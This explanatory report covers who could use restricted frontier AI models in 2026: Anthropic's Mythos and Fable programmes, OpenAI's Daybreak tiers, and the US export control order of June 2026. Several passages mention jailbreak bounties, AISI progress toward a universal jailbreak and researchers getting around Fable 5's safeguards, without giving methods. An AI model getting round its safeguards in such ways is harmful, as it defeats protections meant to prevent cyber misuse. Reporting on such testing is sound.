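# Who gets access to frontier AI models: non-US governments, allied safety institutes and voluntary international agreements

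## What access to a frontier model means and who controls it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write and check software, read long documents and work through tasks on a computer with little supervision. US companies make all but a few of these models, and until 2026 they usually sold the best ones to customers in most of the world. In April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced a model that it would give only to approved organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In June the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models for some weeks. An allied government that wanted such a model now needed a company's approval and, at times, the US government's.

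### How a company can withdraw a model

A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to a request. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they own or rent. Customers send text or code to these servers, where the model processes it, and receive only the answer. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model of April 2026, was offered this way. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the model's access programme, participants could send requests through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

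Under this arrangement, customers abroad get "access to capability rather than possession of technology" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). They can use the model, but its weights stay in the United States. Because every answer comes from the company's servers, the company can cut customers off at any moment, leaving them with no copy to keep using.

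At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version on general sale, and Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The company could not screen its users by nationality, according to CFR, a US foreign relations think tank. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, which did not require recalling a product or seizing copies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

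A company can also change the terms while the service keeps running. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days so its staff could study attempts to bypass the model's protections. A bank may accept this, but a cyber agency that submits its own systems' source code, including unfixed flaws, has more reason to hesitate.

### Four kinds of access

The word "access" covers several different permissions, and a good deal of confusion in the disputes of 2026 comes from running them together.

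Ordinary use means using the model with its safeguards on, as the public does. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Anthropic acknowledged that many users of Fable 5, for example, found its safeguards too broad, and CFR noted complaints that the model refused cyber questions and passed users on to less capable models. A ministry with a Fable 5 subscription could use it to draft letters and write software, but its security requests met the same refusals as everyone else's.

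Defensive access is permission to use a restricted model, usually with some of those safeguards lifted, to find and fix flaws in one's own systems. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. Its researchers tested the findings on real equipment, and MikroTik then released fixes. This account comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, and the company has an interest in reporting good news, though the fixes are public. Defensive access is deliberately limited. For example, participants in Anthropic's programme may use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*.

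Testing access lets an outside body evaluate what harm a model could do and how well its safeguards hold. The evaluation often takes place before release, when the company can still make changes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is the best-known tester outside the United States. In May 2026 it reported that it had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model tried to break into. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the model completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Before Fable 5 launched, testers from AISI, the US government, private firms and Anthropic together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards.

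Holding a model's weights differs from other forms of access because the developer cannot take them back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The holder can run such a model on its own machines, keep its data at home, remove the safeguards and run whatever tests it likes. The US government's testing centre has assessed GLM-5.2, according to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. However, open-weight models are weaker than the leading closed models. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about level with closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

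Having one of these permissions does not grant the others. If ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, may run Mythos over its own code, it can learn where that code is weak, but not whether the model would help an amateur attack a hospital or how easily a determined user could get around its refusals. To find out, the agency's staff would have to attempt the uses that a defence-only permission rules out. Likewise, when AISI tests a model before release, British hospitals and power companies gain no right to scan their systems with it.

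Official statements can leave the type of access unclear. On 10 September a spokesman for the European Commission said that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and "is testing it now". But Techzine, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, had earlier described the offer as a place in the defensive programme. Business Standard's later story, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access but does not give the agreed terms. "Testing" may therefore mean only that ENISA is trying the model out.

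Permission also covers only a particular version, so an agency with access to one model has to negotiate again when the next is launched. The same spokesman said that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which had come out on 1 September. According to a *Financial Times* report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI did not get it for testing either, although the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

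### Why cyber capability made access a matter between governments

Governments have more reason to quarrel over access to a model that finds zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, than over access to a chatbot, since whoever finds such a flaw first can either repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic claimed that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Ministries, banks and power grids in every country run the same few operating systems, so a flaw that one state's agencies discover usually exists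 in its allies' networks too. Governments without access to the model still get some of the benefit, because when a participant in the programme repairs Linux, they can install the repair too. But nobody else will scan the software that a government wrote for itself, and until a repair exists, the finder knows of a flaw that the others do not. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Washington, by the time NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July, as deciding which allies could use the most cyber-capable models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treated the June order as a possible first step towards handling AI development in general as a security matter.

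### Who decides

Two companies and six public bodies do most of the deciding, testing and asking.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models and selects the organisations that may use Mythos.
- OpenAI makes the GPT models and, through a programme called Daybreak, supplies cyber models to NATO's communications agency, to ENISA and to the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland.
- The US Commerce Department administers export controls, legal rules that require a government licence before a technology passes to foreign persons or countries. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the June order.
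- The White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates US cyber policy. Congress created the post for that purpose, as Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, recalls.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Until the autumn of 2026 its name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
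- AISI, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff.
- ENISA advises EU institutions and member states on cybersecurity and has no power to license AI models.
- The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

Authority within the US government is unclear, and it shifted during the year. ONCD has only a few dozen staff, yet it reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order on AI security that President Trump issued on 2 June, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government. The order gave the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, the task of deciding which models count as "covered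 frontier models", and gave NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consultative role. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed officials, that the Commerce Secretary had invited the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser to manage CAISI jointly with him (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The Associated Press cited two former officials, also unnamed, who said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

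CAISI, AISI's counterpart in Washington, is a small testing body that some foreign institutes see as their natural partner. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It also has a role in trade diplomacy, since NIST lists among its tasks the defence of US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

### Promises, contracts, regulations and treaties

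How secure this access is depends on whether it rests on a voluntary commitment, a contract, a regulation or a treaty. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, by a state or a company, that no court or regulator can enforce. A contract binds the parties who sign it, and a court can award damages for a breach. A regulation binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. The AI Act, for example, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and it empowers the European Commission to evaluate such models and fine their makers. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it usually binds companies only once those states have written it into their own law.

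In June 2026 the US adopted the weakest of these arrangements and, ten days later, a very strong one. The executive order of 2 June set up a framework in which developers may show the government new models before release and help it choose trusted early users. In a summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stressed that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. CAISI's testing agreements are also voluntary, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. On 12 June, Commerce issued an order under its export control powers, which Anthropic immediately treated as binding. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, pointed out that the executive order gives Commerce only a consultative role in developing the tests, yet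 the department claims sweeping authority over who may use the models. Reddie considers it debatable whether existing export law supports that claim, because lawmakers had in mind goods and files that move from one country to another.

A contract with a US company does not guarantee a foreign government access to a model, because the company will obey a US export control order first. Paying customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Companies' voluntary cooperation with the US government is also less voluntary than it sounds, since that government can close their foreign markets in an evening. This gives Washington leverage that London and Brussels lack. Neither has a power comparable to the June order, although Brussels can set conditions for selling in its own market.

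### Chronology, April to November 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to approved organisations.
- 2 June: President Trump issues an executive order with a voluntary framework for government access to new models before release.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disables both for all customers.
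- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts the controls.
- 1 September: Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, reportedly without prior testing by AISI.
- 10 September: The European Commission confirms that ENISA has access to Mythos 5.
- 17 November: OpenAI announces at a conference in Izmir that it supplies NATO with cyber models, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports.

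## How companies choose who may use a restricted model

Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview itself, and most organisations had no formal way to apply. Six months later it opened its Mythos models to applicants under published rules. By then OpenAI had built a similar system of graded permissions. Under both systems, the company still decides who gets access.

### Project Glasswing

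Project Glasswing, the access programme for Mythos, began on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It offered the whole group up to $100 million in free usage. Partners could use the model to search their own code for flaws and to do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, could ask for access through a separate scheme. Other organisations spent the next two months privately lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI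 are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting the model. Many came from industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare, and many others were vendors whose code governments and companies around the world rely on. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the partners have in common that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it made the estimate or call the figure a threshold.

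Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the 150 new groups. Axios reported that more than 200 "companies and governments" had access, but Anthropic's announcement does not make clear whether any of the 150 was a government body. Anthropic named the launch partners and later mentioned a few more, such as the internet company Cloudflare, when it reported results. Other names came from unnamed sources, including that of ENISA, whose access the European Commission later confirmed.

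### What the partners found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. These are the partners' own counts. Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is better evidence of the model's accuracy, because outside experts checked part of the results. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in those projects as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

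Repairs went much more slowly. By that date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports. Part of the gap is because the usual 90 days for a fix had not yet run out.

In October Anthropic gave a much larger total. Its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, and its own scans had added 5,500, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from only 33 reports, which classified flaws differently, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) noted. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Scaling up from 33 reports to some 200 members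 would multiply the total by about six, but the partners that found the most flaws may also have been the most likely to report. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* put the number of patches released at over 9,300, about 7% of the flaws if both figures cover the same ones.

### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic launched the successor to Mythos Preview as two products, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved users. Both use the same underlying model but differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or is suspected of distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model), the classifiers stop Fable 5 from responding and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that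 this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 and planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber ones still on.

Access to this kind of restricted model is largely a setting on a customer's account. In Anthropic's console, an administrator at an approved organisation switches it on. Anthropic kept this arrangement for later versions, and its November product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, again describes a Fable and a Mythos that share one model.

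This makes the classifiers very important, because every Fable 5 customer already uses a model that Anthropic considers too dangerous to offer without them. Before the launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards for any request. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic conceded that it probably cannot rule them out altogether. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice them first.

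In August the company found another way to give customers the model's results without direct access to the model. A malicious user can steer a model only by sending it instructions, so customers who cannot instruct it directly can safely receive more of its results. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), companies with an enterprise subscription could now use a tool called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They get a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an attack. Security firms were to build the model into their own products in the same way. A ministry with such a subscription could get much of the defensive benefit without a place in Glasswing, if it was willing to send its code to a US company.

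### From application to withdrawal

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened the safeguards on less capable Claude models for vetted security staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) described the three tiers of the merged programme:

- Defense Access covers the investigation of break-ins, the analysis of malware and checks on whether a suspected flaw is real.
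- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and simulated attacks.
- Specialized Access permits tests on systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Existing Glasswing members moved here and needed no new approval for the models they already used.

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* at the start of December, applicants first prove their identity. Individuals need a passport or similar document and can apply only for Defense Access. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has lengthened the wait for Red Team Access. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each of those applicants with the US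 government.

Red Team Access also requires evidence of professional work. A company with its own testing team can show a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has paid outsiders for at least 12 months. A testing firm can show an accreditation or its membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Government applicants instead name the team and its leader, give a rough headcount and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They must also provide staff certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

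The security requirements grow with the permissions, presumably because anyone who took over an approved account would also get the loosened safeguards. For Defense Access, staff need a second proof of identity when they log in, and the organisation must replace its API keys, the codes its software uses to connect to the model, every seven days. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. An organisation may give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25.

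Approval covers work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. An organisation needs further approval for each security service it provides to customers. This default suits a bank better than a national cyber agency. The agency spends much of its time on the systems of hospitals, ministries and local councils, and may have to apply again for that work. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier.

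To compare the tiers, the company tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten exercises that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation, running each exercise five times per tier. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat noted that this is practically the model's score without safeguards. By this measure, the largest gain in capability comes with Red Team Access, and an agency with Defense Access still cannot use the model for most realistic attack exercises.

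As with Fable 5, Anthropic stores participants' data by default, though it exempts some customers. Its staff review cases flagged by automatic checks for misuse. The company has also promised a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would partly address a government's concern about handing over its source code.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It may also remove an organisation that serves customers without approval. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

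Foreign governments have most to fear from the grounds for refusal. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the applicant's legal and regulatory environment and the risk that access could be diverted to somebody else or compelled by a third party. The company also takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria are reasonable for a tool that can break into power grids. But the list names no countries, and many national cyber agencies work closely with an intelligence service or belong to one. Such an agency may not be able to tell from the rules whether it qualifies.

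### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI also sorts its users by how far it trusts them, but it trains special models for the most trusted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described the three levels of access it offered in May. The general public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders had the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much more capable. In OpenAI's example, which used a known flaw in the web software React, standard GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration attack. The version for vetted defenders wrote it, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would prepare it for use against a live target.

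In August OpenAI regrouped the access levels under its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models, with looser safeguards on some of them, and Daybreak Red adds the models trained for cyber work. The company then measured how many high-risk requests, such as chaining several exploits together, its models completed under each arrangement. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI built it from, completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. TechRadar, in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, could not verify these figures. If they are right, approval for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to how many of these requests the general model completed.

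GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model from September, came with tighter limits. According to OpenAI, a customer with Daybreak Blue alone gets Astra with its standard safeguards. Astra refuses fewer requests only if the customer's organisation is also approved for Red, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red for the request itself. On 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, to selected Red customers, who need a separate approval to use it. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

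OpenAI's criteria leave more to the reviewer's judgment than Anthropic's lists of certificates do. The company considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It warns customers that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access. OpenAI will also remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is now open only to existing users, from its API on 1 February 2027, and it advises those users to move to another cyber model.

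OpenAI has named some recipients itself, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In November it added Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks as early users of GPT-6 Cyber. Several of these companies had also been Anthropic partners.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
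| Who may apply | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations for every tier | Individuals for Daybreak Blue; organisations for Blue and Red; governments through their own form |
| Criteria | Verified identity, type of work, legal environment, risk of diversion; professional evidence for Red Team Access | Identity and trust, risk, intended use, benefit to wider cybersecurity |
| Known recipients | Eleven launch partners and a few later names; most of the other 190 or so Glasswing members unnamed | Partners that the company names, among them Cisco, CrowdStrike and Mozilla |
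| Restrictions | Own systems unless the company approves client work; data storage by default; user limits in the higher tiers | Systems that the user owns or has permission to test; no customer-facing use; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

### Whom the criteria favour

If a company wants to protect as many people as it can through a few hundred users, it makes sense to choose partners by how many people depend on their code. But this criterion works against small states. Estonia has about 1.3 million inhabitants, so an attack on a system that serves only Estonians could never directly affect 100 million people, however much the country relied on that system. A small state's health register will always rank below a large software vendor by this criterion.

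The paperwork also favours well-resourced organisations. A large bank already has security certificates, accredited testers and centrally managed devices. A ministry in a poor country may have none of these, and it may lack the engineers to check and repair what the model finds. Cost matters less than it did, because Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) it read and $125 for every million it wrote.

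Anthropic and OpenAI both help defenders with less money. An ordinary public body could meet most of the requirements for Defense Access. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help to secure open-source software, which benefits users everywhere. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

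Anthropic published neither the names of the 150 organisations nor a list of their countries, so nobody outside the company can check how many of them are in rich countries. The American launch partners and the criteria suggest that most are.

### The criticism and the companies' reply

Axios argued that selective access had made AI companies a new centre of power in cybersecurity. A security vendor with the best model can find flaws and build products that its rivals cannot match, and Anthropic or OpenAI decides which vendor gets that model. Both companies also make money from the arrangement, since they can sell their most capable models to paying customers while keeping them from the public. Axios noted that both were considering a stock market listing. In the spring, applicants that Anthropic did not select had no published rules to check the decision against and could not find out which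 of their competitors had been given access.

In May and at the start of June, Anthropic said that general release of a model like Mythos had to wait because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 9 June, a week after repeating this, Anthropic declared its new safeguards good enough for the general release of Fable 5. They met that standard by blocking a great deal of legitimate security work along with the dangerous kind. The companies still lack a filter precise enough to allow a question from a hospital's security team and block the same question from an extortionist. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying users and watching for misuse.

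This is a good reason to restrict the models, but it does not explain why one water company should get Mythos and another should not. The rules Anthropic published in October answer part of the complaint, since applicants can now see what evidence they need. However, Anthropic still makes the final decision, and most of the recipients remain unknown. Some secrecy is defensible, because a full list would show attackers whose code was being examined and might contain unrepaired flaws.

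Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue, which has the lower permissions, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's 2% figure supports their complaint, although AISI found that the best open-weight models were several months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks.

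In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from governments and companies might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. When it rebuilt the programme in October, it continued to select participants itself and gave the US government a role in reviewing applicants for the highest tier.

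## How the US government controls foreign access

The US government can forbid Anthropic or OpenAI to serve a foreign agency, even one on the company's own list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did this with an export control order on Anthropic's two newest models. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The formal controls lasted 18 days. Since then the government has relied mainly on requests to the companies and on a review process whose rules it had still not published in October.

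### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter to stop exporting both models to any destination or any foreign national. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

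The order made no exception for allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations Lutnick cited define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organization not incorporated there. The restriction therefore applied equally to a German ministry, a Canadian bank and a French engineer working in Anthropic's own offices on a temporary visa. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

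The administration and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of what led to the order. The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) when officials had first raised the problem, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause and who had done the technical evaluation. They requested answers by 26 June.

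### What the later letters released

On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. He wrote that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, for those organisations' foreign employees or for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Access for everyone else still required a licence, and Fable 5 remained switched off.

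The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described them as US institutions, including government agencies. Anthropic also mentioned only US organisations. So a Dutch citizen at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5 again, but the Dutch government could not.

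Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. His letter covered exports, transfers within a foreign country and access by foreigners in the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

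Reports differ on what this left restricted. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treated the decision as removing the last restriction, and PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reported that Anthropic could restore broader access at home and overseas. Both are right about the law. But Anthropic's announcement of 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), said that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 was back only for a set of US organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to other domestic and international partners. A line added to the announcement on 1 July states that access to both models "is now restored", without specifying for whom.

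| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 for US organisations | Mythos 5 for foreign organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for foreign nationals; off for everyone | Licence needed for foreign staff; off for everyone | Licence needed; off |
| 26 June | No change | Available to listed organisations, including their foreign staff | Licence needed unless listed; no foreign recipient reported |
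| 30 June | No licence needed; on sale worldwide from 1 July | No licence needed; others besides the listed organisations still waiting | No licence needed; Anthropic still coordinating access with the government |

After 30 June, no export order prevented foreign agencies from using Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still consulting the US government before restoring the model to partners abroad. It is unclear from the published summaries of Anthropic's commitments whether it had to, and Spencer Fane pointed out that the specific terms remain undisclosed. The European Commission did not confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5 until September.

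### Why access can count as an export

The US controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations. A licence is the government's permission for a particular transfer or set of transfers, and an exporter who proceeds without a required licence risks criminal penalties.

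Companies can usually look up whether a product needs a licence, but the June order was an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau confidentially notifies one company in writing that something it exports now requires one. The bureau does not first have to publish a rule and collect comments on it, so the letter is useful in an emergency. This process also meant that Anthropic's foreign customers learned of the restriction from the company, after they had already lost access.

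Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a section of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Neither provision is a good fit for the order. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that the Act requires for controls on emerging technology. The military intelligence rule concerns a few hostile states, but the order also restricts access for Denmark. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the public record supports a fear of foreign military intelligence using these models, but finds no precedent for responding with a licence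 requirement for every foreign person in the world.

The restriction on foreigners inside the United States comes from the older idea of a "deemed export". The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is because people can take knowledge home with them. An engineer who studies the plans of a jet engine in Ohio may be able to build it abroad without shipping any parts. Applied to AI models, the rule can affect how customers use them within their own businesses. Greenberg Traurig warned that a US company might be exporting whenever a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to a controlled model, even if the employee did not know which model answered.

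### Whether answering a request exports anything

These controls apply to Fable 5 only if using a model counts as receiving it. A user in Warsaw sends a question and gets text back, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

Commerce's past guidance suggests that using a model remotely is not an export. In 2016 the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that potential access is not a release. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a customer who uses software on a remote server, without receiving the technology or source code, has not received an export. Those opinions were still on its website in the summer of 2026, and much of the cloud computing industry relies on them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had also supported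 the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. That support suggests it did not already have the power.

Commerce's best reply is probably that competitors can use distillation to copy part of a model's ability from its answers, without access to its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled person can laboriously work back from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the source code that programmers write. Yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule, even though sharing it reveals more than answering a question does. By the same reasoning, the Review argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's reply a controlled release.

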